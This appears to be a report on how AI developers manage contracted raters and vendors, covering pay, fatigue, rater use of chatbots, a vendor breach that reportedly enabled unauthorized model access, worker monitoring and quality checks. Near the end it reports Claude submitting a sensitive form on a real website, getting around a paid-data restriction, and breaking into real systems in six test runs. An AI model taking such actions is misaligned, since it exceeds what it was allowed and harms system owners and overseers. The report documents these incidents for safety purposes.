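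The developer can also check whether reporters stop getting work, as many injured agency workers in Underhill and Quinlan's study did after claiming compensation. It could compare how many reporters and non-reporters are still getting tasks 90 days later. Suppose 15% of 200 reporters are no longer getting tasks, compared with 8% of non-reporters in the same teams. That is 14 more reporters than expected, which is a good reason to ask the vendor about each one. Only the developer should make this comparison, because the vendor would otherwise learn who the reporters are.

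### Whether such channels raise reporting

The evidence is indirect. The experience of safety representatives on North Sea platforms suggests that a formal channel does little if workers expect to be ignored or punished. In Probst and colleagues' 2013 survey, people who felt secure in their jobs reported nearly all their accidents, which gives some reason to think that job security matters. Rebitzer's finding about petrochemical plants that required contractors to report problems to the plant is also encouraging, but that study counted accidents, not reports. None of these studies introduced a direct channel and measured reporting before and after.

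The number of reports will not settle the question, because it can rise when the work becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to speak. A developer can address this by creating a second record and using Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti's method. It could hide 200 conversations with known problems among the ordinary ones and count how many the raters report. If they report 60, the reporting rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 37%. In the example of 4 filed reports per 100 workers, the true rate would then be between about 11 and 17 per 100, well above the employees' 7.5.

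This test has two weaknesses. Planted problems may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, and a rater who reports nothing may have missed the problem, which calls for training, or may have seen it and kept quiet. The scoring form can help tell these two cases apart. If a rater gave the answer the lowest safety score but never pressed the button, they noticed the danger and either did not think it worth reporting or did not dare to.

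## Setting pay, pace and working conditions

A rater paid by the item loses money by reading carefully or stopping to report a problem. Suppose a rater earns $2 per conversation and spends six minutes on each, which comes to $20 an hour. If careful reading takes nine minutes, the rater earns $13.33 an hour, a third less.

Refusing to pay for bad ratings closes this gap only if the client rejects a great many of them. If it accepts every careful rating but rejects a share *p* of the rushed ones, both ways of working pay the same when:

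$$20 \times (1 - p) = 13.33, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.33$$

Most conversations are easy, and a rushed rater will get most of them right. If the client rejects 10% of rushed ratings, rushing still earns $18 an hour. A higher price per conversation doesn't remove the reward for rushing either:

| Pay | Hourly earnings at six minutes each | Hourly earnings at nine minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per conversation | $20.00 | $13.33 |
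| $3 per conversation | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| $20 per hour | $20.00 | $20.00 |

At $3, a careful rater earns a better wage but could still earn half as much again by skimming.

### Piece rates and injuries

Pay by output, called a *piece rate*, usually makes people produce more. *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012) tested whether it also leads to more injuries, using European surveys from 2000 and 2005 that covered 34,044 employees outside the public sector. Of those on piece rates, 14.4% reported a workplace injury, compared with 7.5% of the rest.

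Factories use piece rates more than offices do, so part of that difference comes from the type of job. Bender and colleagues looked at manual workers alone and adjusted for their hours, experience, occupation, industry, working speed and exposure to nine physical hazards. Injuries were still about five percentage points more common among those on piece rates. Working speed explained little of the link. Another possible explanation is that people on piece rates neglect things they aren't paid for, such as maintaining a machine or taking a break. A rater might similarly skip reading an update to the guidelines.

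Each person gave only one interview, so the surveys cannot show whether piece rates make people take risks or attract people who take risks anyway. But the link was about twice as strong among workers who could choose their own pace and the order of their tasks (8.1 percentage points, against 4.2 for others). We would expect this if piece rates changed people's behaviour, because these workers have more freedom to respond.

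Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, compared the same American workers over time under different pay arrangements. They found that manual workers' injury risk rose substantially with performance pay. A lasting trait such as recklessness cannot explain that increase, though a worker's tasks may have changed along with the pay. Cambodian garment workers on piece rates had 5.87 times the odds of reporting an injury, according to *Piece Rate, Productivity and Occupational Health in the Global Economy* (2021).

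This is fairly good evidence about manual work. For non-manual workers, the European difference was only 1.4 percentage points, and Bender and colleagues excluded the self-employed, who include many data workers. The findings on quality are more useful to a developer. Firms tend to use piece rates where they can define and check good work cheaply. Fruit pickers, for example, earn money only for unbruised fruit of the right size and colour. Some American call centres pay staff for each claim or debt they settle, and check a random share of calls for phone manners, which are easy to observe.

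A vendor that pays per item for harder judgements, such as rating a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, may end up checking only what is easy to check, such as whether the rater filled in every box.

### The trucking company that raised pay

Long-distance truck drivers' mistakes, like those of hospital cleaners, mostly hurt other people. Each year from 2016 to 2021, crashes involving large trucks in the United States killed roughly 500 truck drivers and about 2,800 people in other vehicles, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024).

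In February 1997, the trucking company J.B. Hunt raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39%. An early analysis of the company's records linked the higher pay to about 50% fewer crashes. The company still paid drivers by the mile, so this is evidence about how much to pay people, not whether to use piece rates.

Much of that drop may have come from changes in which drivers Hunt employed, rather than from how drivers responded to higher pay. Hunt used to hire beginners and train them, but it began recruiting experienced drivers when it raised pay. It also had a policy of keeping only its safest existing drivers. The National Academies could not tell how much of the improvement came from the pay itself.

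Rodriguez, Rocha and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Truck Driver Wages and Working Conditions on Highway Safety*, tried to separate these effects using records of 11,540 Hunt drivers from two 13-month periods, one before the raise and one after. They adjusted for age, miles driven, time with the company and other factors. Each percentage point of a driver's raise was associated with 0.23% fewer expected crashes. For a 39% raise, that is about 9% fewer, a worthwhile reduction but far less than half. Drivers hired at higher pay rates also crashed less, which the researchers attribute to higher pay attracting better drivers.

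A later study, *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006), also adjusted for earlier driving experience and experience gained on the job. Crashes still fell among drivers who had worked for Hunt before the raise and stayed afterwards. Higher pay made drivers less likely to leave, but the lower turnover prevented crashes only by keeping the older, more experienced drivers.

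Both studies cover a single company and don't compare it with a similar company that left pay unchanged, so something else that happened in 1997 could explain part of the result. The National Academies found insufficient evidence on whether paying by the mile is dangerous, because almost every long-distance company pays this way.

Low pay may also lead tired people to keep working. The National Academies describe an analysis of drivers' self-reported hours in which the best-paid drivers worked about 60 hours a week, while those earning roughly 18% less per mile would work about 70. Data workers on low piece rates could respond similarly, and nobody limits their total hours across platforms.

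A developer that raises raters' pay might therefore get better work from the raters it has, attract better ones, and keep experienced ones longer. It would lose most of the retention benefit if it kept replacing its workforce every few weeks.

### Data workers who pass tasks to AI models

A rater who pastes each conversation into a chatbot and copies its verdict might need only a minute for each. At $2 per conversation, the rater would earn $120 an hour, and the client would have to reject 89% of these ratings for careful reading to pay as much.

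*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reported that workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk often used language models, and that this could make their output more uniform. More recently, a New Scientist investigation found that many of the people who train the most advanced models were using chatbots against their companies' rules, according to a summary by Benja (2026) in an Albanian news article, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*. Managers at the training platform Outlier wavered between tolerating this and banning it, according to an excerpt that a commenter posted in a forum thread started by Infrapink.

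Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their work for using AI, and one of them said it happens "all the time". One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. None of these reports gives the share of ratings that came from AI, and a count of dismissals would miss people who hid their use of it well.

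AI-generated data is not always bad, and some companies make it deliberately. The problem here is that the developer thinks it has bought independent human judgements. Suppose three raters judge each conversation and the developer uses the majority verdict. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in this share of cases:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

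If all three raters copy the verdict of one chatbot that is also wrong 10% of the time, their majority verdict will be wrong 10% of the time instead of 2.8%. They will also agree perfectly, which the developer may mistake for a sign of quality.

The harm to evaluation data can be even greater. If raters test a new model by asking a closely related chatbot to judge its answers, the chatbot is likely to share the model's weaknesses and approve its mistakes. The developer could collect chatbot ratings itself for much less than $2, and would then know their source.

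It is difficult to catch contractors using AI. Cox quotes a document telling reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Under the same instructions, they may not tell a worker why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it. Some workers already know how to hide it; one trainer in the New Scientist investigation told chatbots to leave out the usual signs of AI writing.

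Workers wrongly accused of using AI find it hard to defend themselves when the vendor keeps the reason for its suspicion secret. Suppose 10 out of 100 workers use AI, and reviewers catch 7 of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the other 90. They would accuse 11 or 12 people, about 39% of them innocent. Before removing anyone, the vendor could ask the worker to explain two or three recent ratings in a short paid call. An honest rater can usually do that without knowing what caused the suspicion.

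A blanket ban on AI tools also covers harmless uses. The reviewers in Cox's report are not allowed to use even Grammarly or translation tools. A developer could let workers use AI to correct their grammar if they declare it, while still forbidding them to ask it for a verdict. The developer would then know which comments AI had edited and could exclude them where the wording matters.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on several companies' models and sometimes chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst. If 5% of raters choose randomly between two answers, about 2.5% of all choices will be wrong as a result, or 5% if those raters always pick the worse answer. Better pay might not have changed the contractor's mind, because they wanted to sabotage the training.

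### Unpaid waiting and short projects

Workers can earn less per hour than the advertised wage because time spent waiting for tasks is often unpaid. In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they earned anything while no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. If that worker also waited eight hours without pay, the effective wage would be $11.76 an hour.

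Workers who do not know when tasks will arrive may be exhausted when they do them. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a magazine feature in which work arrived at 7 p.m. and nobody would say how long it would last. "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not," one worker wrote, and colleagues exchanged tips for staying awake. A vendor planning a night shift would have had to consider fatigue, but here the workers had to manage it themselves.

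Some platforms pay only for a particular result. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a worker who writes mathematics questions explains that a question earns nothing if the AI model answers it correctly and quickly, so an hour's work can go unpaid. The developer wants hard questions, but this rule also rewards confusing ones, and a worker who has already worked an hour unpaid has a strong reason to submit one. Other mathematicians must approve each question, but reviewing pays half the advertised rate.

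Projects can also end without warning. *I Work in Hollywood*, an essay by someone from the film and television industry who trains AI, describes a project whose chat channels and documents disappeared within a couple of hours. A team leader had told the author to treat the work as a "second job" and not to rely on it.

People who expect a project to end soon have less reason to do it well. At the median earnings in the American survey, a worker caught cheating would lose at most $870 of future pay on a two-week project, compared with up to $22,620 on a one-year contract. Longer contracts therefore discourage cheating, and they give raters time to learn from their mistakes. But they give workers more to lose by reporting a problem, so a developer that lengthens contracts needs to protect those who report.

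Data-work vendors prefer to keep the same workers because turnover is costly, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making.

### Psychological harm

In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published in Dawn, the Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi describes spending days looking at crime scenes. To train an AI system to write autopsy reports, labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them. He said they received no mental health support.

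Red-teamers and chatbot testers may have to produce disturbing material as well as look at it. Workers suing Scale AI in the United States said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison someone or commit suicide. Scale AI would not comment on the lawsuits, but told AFP that it always warns workers about such topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

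Practice varies between vendors. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Google rater who said she had no warning that her job involved distressing content, and had panic attacks while trying to finish dozens of ten-minute tasks a day. Even where workers are allowed to abandon a task, those paid by the task may not be able to afford to, because someone who stops after 20 minutes is not paid for that time.

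It is much less clear how common the harm is. GIZ lists anxiety, depression, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among moderators and others who handle sensitive data, and says that support from people trained to treat trauma is extremely limited. These findings come from consultations and earlier research, and they do not show what share of workers is affected. Du and Okolo cite a survey of 76 workers that recorded 60 incidents, but one worker could account for several incidents, so the survey does not show the share either. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the workers would have had the same symptoms in another insecure job.

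Surveys of current staff can miss many of the people who were harmed. Suppose 100 people start work as moderators, 30 develop serious symptoms, and 20 of those 30 leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find symptoms in 10 of them, or 12.5%, although 30% of the original group developed symptoms. A developer should therefore also survey people who have left. An outside clinician should run the survey so that the vendor does not see individual answers.

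Distress may lead a moderator to look away quickly and miss something, or to get used to violence and start rating it as mild. A developer could show moderators some of the same items a few months apart to see whether their ratings change, using no more disturbing material than the comparison needs.

Vendors should provide basic protections, such as warnings and the right to stop, without waiting for a trial. Other measures, such as a hotline, may go unused or fail to help. A vendor could test a measure by introducing it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing symptoms, resignations and accuracy with the other half after three months. A trial could also compare different kinds of counselling or different limits on exposure. The vendor should then extend whatever works to everyone.

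### Why vendors and developers use these terms

Vendors defend per-task pay mainly by pointing to flexibility. Scale AI told Silva that workers on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose when and how much to work, and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Appen, another large vendor, said it had introduced new rates so that everyone earns at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Mercor also stresses that its contractors choose their own hours. Choosing their hours helps people who have children or another job, but it helps less when tasks appear at 7 p.m. and are gone by morning.

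Piece rates also let a vendor pay remote workers without monitoring their time. If it pays by the hour, it needs some way to know that they are working. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, according to Futurism, and Outlier has used a program that takes screenshots at random. Some workers might prefer a piece rate to this kind of monitoring.

Contracts are short partly because developers change their plans suddenly. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone does not show that the raise was the reason. But a vendor that depends so heavily on one client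 may reasonably hesitate to raise wages or promise anyone a year's work.

In 2025, Google also cut ties with Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of it. Google reportedly wanted to keep its plans from Meta. Other clients left too, and a month later Scale AI said it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Google had a sensible commercial reason, but the workers had no influence over the deal and could not prepare for it.

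Developers want low prices and the ability to stop a project that is not working. They may need thousands of raters one month and none the next. A vendor with several clients could give raters steadier work by moving them between projects, without forcing any one developer to keep buying work it no longer needs.

### Choosing better terms

Hourly pay is a better default than piece rates for safety judgements. The developer has to pay the vendor by the hour as well, or the vendor will still profit when its raters hurry. Piece rates are reasonable for work that is easy to check, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians.

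An hourly wage does not relieve time pressure if the vendor dismisses anyone who completes fewer than ten conversations an hour, since that target allows an average of only six minutes for each. The developer should base the workload on how long its own staff take when they work carefully. It should apply any target to a whole week rather than to each task, since a long conversation can easily take twice the average.

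If the developer has to use piece rates, a minimum time per task reduces the reward for rushing. Suppose the rating software will not accept a $2 rating in less than eight minutes. A rater who always submits as soon as possible earns $15 an hour, so the careful rater's $13.33 is 11% lower, compared with 33% lower without the minimum. The minimum should depend on the length of the conversation, or raters will waste time on short ones. It doesn't guarantee attention, because a rater can still leave the page open and do something else.

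Limits on exposure are harder to set because the evidence does not show how many hours are safe. If a project involves 100 hours of severe material a day, it needs 13 people at eight hours each or 50 at two hours each. The lower limit greatly reduces each person's exposure but exposes almost four times as many people. The developer should first try to reduce the total exposure, for example by using software to remove duplicates and by showing images small and in grey until the worker chooses to enlarge them. Workers who reach the limit, whatever it is, should spend the rest of the shift on other paid work.

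A developer could guarantee a minimum number of paid hours for three or six months and let the vendor move workers to another project if the first ends early. Those hours should include waiting time, which would give the vendor a reason to schedule tasks properly, because idle workers would cost it money.

Two weeks' paid notice costs little on a long project. For 1,000 raters at the median American earnings, it comes to $870,000, or about 4% of their annual wages. On a two-week project, the same notice would double the wage bill. On short projects, the developer could instead state the end date at the start and pay people until then even if the work stops sooner, so that they know what they will earn when they accept the job.

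## Limiting what vendors can see and reach

Contract workers who join and leave projects every few weeks all need logins, and their vendor stores their personal details alongside its clients' instructions and data. Someone who breaks into the vendor may therefore get information that a developer guards closely on its own computers. In spring 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, a vendor that works for several leading developers. Information from that breach reportedly helped a group of outsiders use an Anthropic model without authorization.

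### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, hackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that companies use to connect their software to AI models. The altered versions copied passwords and access keys from any system that installed them. They were available for only about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), but programmers download LiteLLM 97 million times a month. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

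An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers. Mercor emailed workers about the incident in early April but did not tell them until June 25 which of their details the intruder had taken.

Accounts of how much the intruder took differ widely. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale. The hackers' claims and court filings describe about four terabytes, mostly video interview recordings and identity documents, along with source code and a user database. Mercor's published findings do not confirm those amounts. A lawsuit filed on April 1 alleged that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people.

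The official count is about half that. The State of Indiana's list of data breaches, *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), gives a total of 21,677 people affected. This is about 0.4% of Mercor's nearly five million experts, which fits the "very limited subset" that Mercor (2026) described when it finished its investigation. But Mercor presumably supplied the number, which may leave out workers abroad whom American law did not require it to notify.

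Developers had more reason to worry about their own secrets. Wired reported that the Mercor breach might have revealed how several of them select data, instruct raters and train models. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Mercor shared its findings privately with each customer, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

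Meta paused its work with Mercor, then ended it after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In June, Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of Meta unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was discussing a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October. Developers therefore probably can't rely on lost business to make vendors improve their security.

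### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April to only about 40 companies, because a model that finds security weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. Mozilla had used it to find and patch 271 weaknesses in the Firefox browser.

Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Anthropic's Mythos model since the day the company announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises how they reportedly did it. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had some access through that job. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Its members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

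Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment. Anthropic did not name the vendor or confirm that information from Mercor had played any part, and it does not appear to have published its findings.

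The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it very likely had access. The connection with Mercor is less certain because it depends on Bloomberg's account alone. If that account is right, even a "very limited" leak of customer information can be serious, since a few facts about a developer's habits can help someone who already has some access elsewhere.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A made-up example shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak that month is:

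$$\text{2,000 people: } 1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 86\%$$

$$\text{200 people: } 1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Giving fewer people access would help more than careful vetting. Vetting might halve the risk that any one person leaks, but with 2,000 people the chance of a leak would still be 63%.

### Why one vendor's weakness affects several developers

A breach at a vendor like Mercor can expose customers even if nobody has broken into their own systems, as TechRepublic notes in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The faulty test environments at Irregular likewise affected several developers at once.

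Suppose five developers each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 4% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five developers suffer one in the same year is about one in 10 million. If all five use the same vendor, it is 4%. Each developer's own risk is the same in both cases, so no developer has much reason to object to sharing. But one breach of a shared vendor could give a thief all five companies' methods, or access to their unreleased models.

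In practice, sharing a vendor also changes the 4%. Hackers have more to gain from breaking into a vendor with five famous clients, but such a vendor can also afford better security than five small vendors can. A developer should find out whether its vendor has spent the money on security, and whether it keeps each client's data and keys separate so that a thief who gets one client's data does not get everyone's.

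Independent evaluators are attractive targets too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill on publicly available models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither incident revealed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A developer should ask its vendors for similar reports, because a vendor that waits for a serious breach misses earlier chances to fix its defences.

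### Controls and what they cost

Developers have several ways to limit what a vendor's staff, or someone who steals their passwords, can reach. All of them take time or get in the way of work:

| Control | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | Each account opens only what its current task needs | Workers wait when they need something else, and someone has to approve it |
| Separate accounts | Each person has their own login for each client | Setting up and supporting many more logins |
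| Expiry dates | A login stops working unless a manager renews it | Renewals, and workers locked out in the middle of a shift |
| Prompt removal of leavers | The vendor reports every departure on the same day | Daily checks of the vendor's staff list against the logins |
| Logs the developer can read | The developer sees what each account opened and when | Storage, and staff time spent on false alarms |
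| Right to cut a vendor off | The developer can block all the vendor's accounts at once | Work stops and raters may lose pay |

High turnover makes the removal of leavers more important than it looks. Suppose a vendor has 400 accounts on a developer's system, 60% of its workers leave each year, and it takes 10 days to close a leaver's account. The number of former workers who can still log in on an average day is:

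$$400 \times 0.6 \times \frac{10}{365} \approx 6.6$$

On average, about seven former vendor workers could therefore still open the developer's material on any given day. Some of them may be angry about how the job ended. If the vendor closed accounts within a day of workers leaving, the average would be less than one.

The vendor will also miss some leavers. If it misses 5%, that is 12 accounts a year, and after three years 36 would still work. With a 30-day expiry date, a forgotten account would last about 15 days on average, so there would usually be no more than one active at any time. Renewing 400 accounts every 30 days means nearly 4,900 renewals a year, or about 160 hours of work at two minutes each. This work catches forgotten accounts only if managers read the list before approving it.

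Revoking access when people leave would not have stopped the reported access to Mythos Preview, because the contractor in the group apparently still had the job. Giving each worker only the access their task requires might have stopped it. A person hired for one task should not be able to open an unrelated model, even after working out where it is. The model should be available only to named accounts approved for it.

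Logs might have revealed the group sooner. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access at the time of publication, which suggests that nobody had noticed or blocked it. But logs help only if someone has time to act on them. If an alarm wrongly flags 1% of 400 accounts each day, investigating the four false alarms at 20 minutes each takes the developer 80 minutes a day. The developer should also keep its own copy of the log, because an intruder who controls the vendor's systems may be able to delete the vendor's copy.

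The Mercor breach called for different protections, since the hackers stole keys through software and did not need a worker's login. Mercor says it now audits outside software, changes its passwords and keys regularly, has independent researchers try to break in, and monitors its systems around the clock. These measures are sensible, but the published list does not mention keeping less data. A developer can protect its material by having raters work on the developer's own platform, as many of Mercor's clients did. It can also require the vendor to delete any copies when a project ends, because blocking the vendor's accounts does not recover files the vendor already has.

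Contractors can lose income when a developer cuts off a vendor. When Meta paused its work with Mercor, contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, according to LLMBase's summary of Wired's reporting, and Mercor tried to find them other work. A developer that wants to be able to stop quickly should agree in advance to pay for hours already scheduled, and have a second vendor or its own staff ready for work that cannot wait.

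The developer should also treat blocking a vendor's access and ending its contract as separate steps, so that the vendor has less reason to hide a breach. The developer could promise to restore access after repairs if the vendor reports a breach within a day, and reserve the right to end the contract immediately if the vendor hides one.

### When secrecy and monitoring go too far

Limiting access should not deprive raters of the context they need to judge answers well. For each fact, the developer should ask whether knowing it could change a rating. Raters rarely need to know, for example, when the company plans to release a model or how it combines their ratings with other data.

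Monitoring workers can also cause harm. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb and its partners filed five complaints about Outlier, Scale AI's training platform, with authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, collects huge amounts of personal data and makes workers go through biometric checks before they can earn money.

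*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports allegations that trackers connected to companies such as TikTok and Facebook receive details of what workers do on the site, and that workers have to prove their identity repeatedly with documents and facial video. Four workers who asked to see their own data say they got no answer.

*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports that the research behind the complaints included 35 interviews and a technical analysis that identified 16 tracking tools. Reuters reported up to 19. The interviews are not enough to show how Outlier treats its whole workforce, but technical analysis can show what the site sends from a worker's browser.

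Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices, that workers agree to them, and that checks and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure correct pay. It also said that it does not sell workers' data or use that data to train customers' models. Regulators have not decided whether Scale AI broke the law.

Its defence is more convincing for some practices than others. Identity checks can stop someone from passing a test and then handing the account to a stranger, and screen recording may discourage a worker from copying a client's data. But Outlier's privacy policy also describes sharing personal information with advertising networks for marketing, and it is much harder to see how that protects a client.

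The claim that workers agree to monitoring also overstates their choice. In Outlier's notice on screen monitoring, Scale AI claims a legitimate business interest, rather than consent, as its legal basis. Workers may refuse, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require monitoring. On those projects, the software captures the screen about once a minute and can pick up private messages or other open tabs. An automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

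Monitoring on this scale also creates more data that hackers could steal. If 1,000 people each work six hours a day and the software captures their screens every minute, it produces 360,000 images a day. Scale AI says it normally deletes such images after seven days. At that rate it would hold about 2.5 million at a time, many showing the confidential material that the monitoring is supposed to protect. Video interviews and identity documents reportedly made up most of what the hackers took from Mercor. Mercor also faces lawsuits alleging that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor disputes the claims.

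Intrusive monitoring may also make workers less willing to report problems. Raters who know that software records every click and may suspend them automatically could reasonably doubt a promise of anonymity. None of the research on Outlier measured this effect, so a developer should ask its own raters about it, including those who have turned down monitored projects.

For most rating work, recording what each account does on the developer's platform can give better protection than capturing workers' screens. The developer can see that someone opened 3,000 conversations in an hour without seeing that person's private messages. Screen capture would not reliably stop a determined thief, who could photograph the screen with a phone. Vendors can also keep less identity data by recording that a worker passed the check and deleting the face scan within days. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification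 data for up to two years after a worker's last contact.

Closer monitoring makes sense for the few people who handle unreleased models or dangerous capabilities. The developer could lend them laptops only for that work, so that monitoring does not reach their private lives. At $1,000 each, laptops for 50 testers would cost $50,000. The developer should tell the testers exactly what it records, who can see the records and when it deletes them. A person should review any alarm before anyone loses work or pay.

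## Checking contracted work and testing which measures reduce incidents

An access log can show that a rater opened 80 conversations in a day, but not whether the rater judged them correctly. The developer has to check the ratings to find that out, and it has to record the results for both employees and contracted workers.

### One record for the whole project

Routine inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to pass over petrochemical plants, partly because of how employers recorded injuries. Frazier, testifying to Congress in 1991 for the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), explained that a contract worker's injury counted towards the contractor's own industry, such as construction, even if it happened inside a chemical plant. In these records, the petrochemical industry had fewer lost-workday injuries than the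 average industry, so OSHA did not class it as high-hazard.

Frazier supported combining the injuries of direct and contract workers at each site so that OSHA could identify the most dangerous plants, not just the most dangerous industries. OSHA would still need the old figures by industry to see how dangerous construction was as a whole. A developer likewise needs an incident total for each project and a separate figure for each vendor.

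Suppose a developer's experts recheck the ratings of 400 dangerous answers on one project. Employees had judged 100 and wrongly approved 5, while a vendor's raters had judged 300 and wrongly approved 36. A record that covered only employees would put the error rate at 5%, but the rate for the whole project is about 10%. The vendor's rate is 12%, perhaps because its raters get harder conversations, so the record should also note the type of task.

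An AI developer's combined record would count several other things:

- weaknesses that testers overlooked and someone else found later;
- test runs that reached real systems;
- psychological injuries among moderators;
- near misses, such as an open internet connection that an engineer discovers ten minutes before a test.

Each count needs a denominator, such as the number of runs or hours worked. Near misses are easy to leave out because they cause no harm. *The mismatch between conceptualization and measurements of safety performance*, a study of 24 construction clients and contractors in Norway, found that they relied mostly on after-the-fact measures such as injury rates.

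Some AI developers have begun to publish reports of minor events. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction on paid data. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It groups them by what the model did. This grouping would also suit a combined record, because the same behaviour could appear in a vendor's test and in the developer's own offices.

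### Hidden test items and double labelling

The developer can measure raters' accuracy by mixing conversations that its own experts have already judged into their normal work. Raters don't know which conversations these are, so a vendor cannot assign its best people to them, as it can in a trial before the contract.

Hidden test items measure a vendor's error rate sooner than an individual rater's. Suppose each rater judges 80 conversations a day and 2% of them are hidden tests. After 20 working days, each rater will have judged 32 test items. A vendor's 200 raters will have judged 6,400 between them, enough to measure a vendor error rate of 10% to within about 0.7 percentage points.

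Thirty-two test items are too few to judge one rater reliably. If the developer dropped everyone who got more than three wrong, it would lose about 40% of the raters whose true error rate is 10% and keep about 9% of those whose true rate is 20%. A bad month is therefore a reason to give a rater more test items, or some help, before deciding whether to drop them.

Test items also become less effective over time, because raters who compare notes will learn to recognise them. The developer therefore has to keep replacing them with recent conversations that look like the rest of the work.

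*Double labelling* means having two people judge the same conversation without seeing each other's answer. It needs no expert answer in advance, but high agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 conversations are dangerous, and each rater catches half of them and raises no false alarms. If their misses are independent, then on average both will catch 5, only one will catch another 10, and both will miss 5. They will agree on 990 of the 1,000 conversations, or 99%, although each missed half of the dangerous ones.

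The developer can get a better estimate from the overlap between the two raters, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. If the first rater catches *a* dangerous conversations, the second catches *b*, and both catch *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is:

$$\frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{10 \times 10}{5} = 20$$

The two raters found 15 different dangerous conversations between them, so about 5 remain undetected. This estimate is reliable only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If all raters miss certain dangerous answers, or both follow the same faulty guideline, the estimate will be too low. Hidden items can reveal these shared mistakes, unless the experts who judged the items made them too. A developer could have a second rater label 10% of the work, which adds about 10% to the cost of rating, and use hidden items throughout.

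### How many test records to read

Outsourced testing leaves a different kind of record, a transcript of what a model wrote and did during each test run. The developer can read a random sample of transcripts to see whether anything went wrong, but sampling is a poor way to find very rare events. For example, Anthropic found that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude broke into real systems during tests in Irregular's environments.

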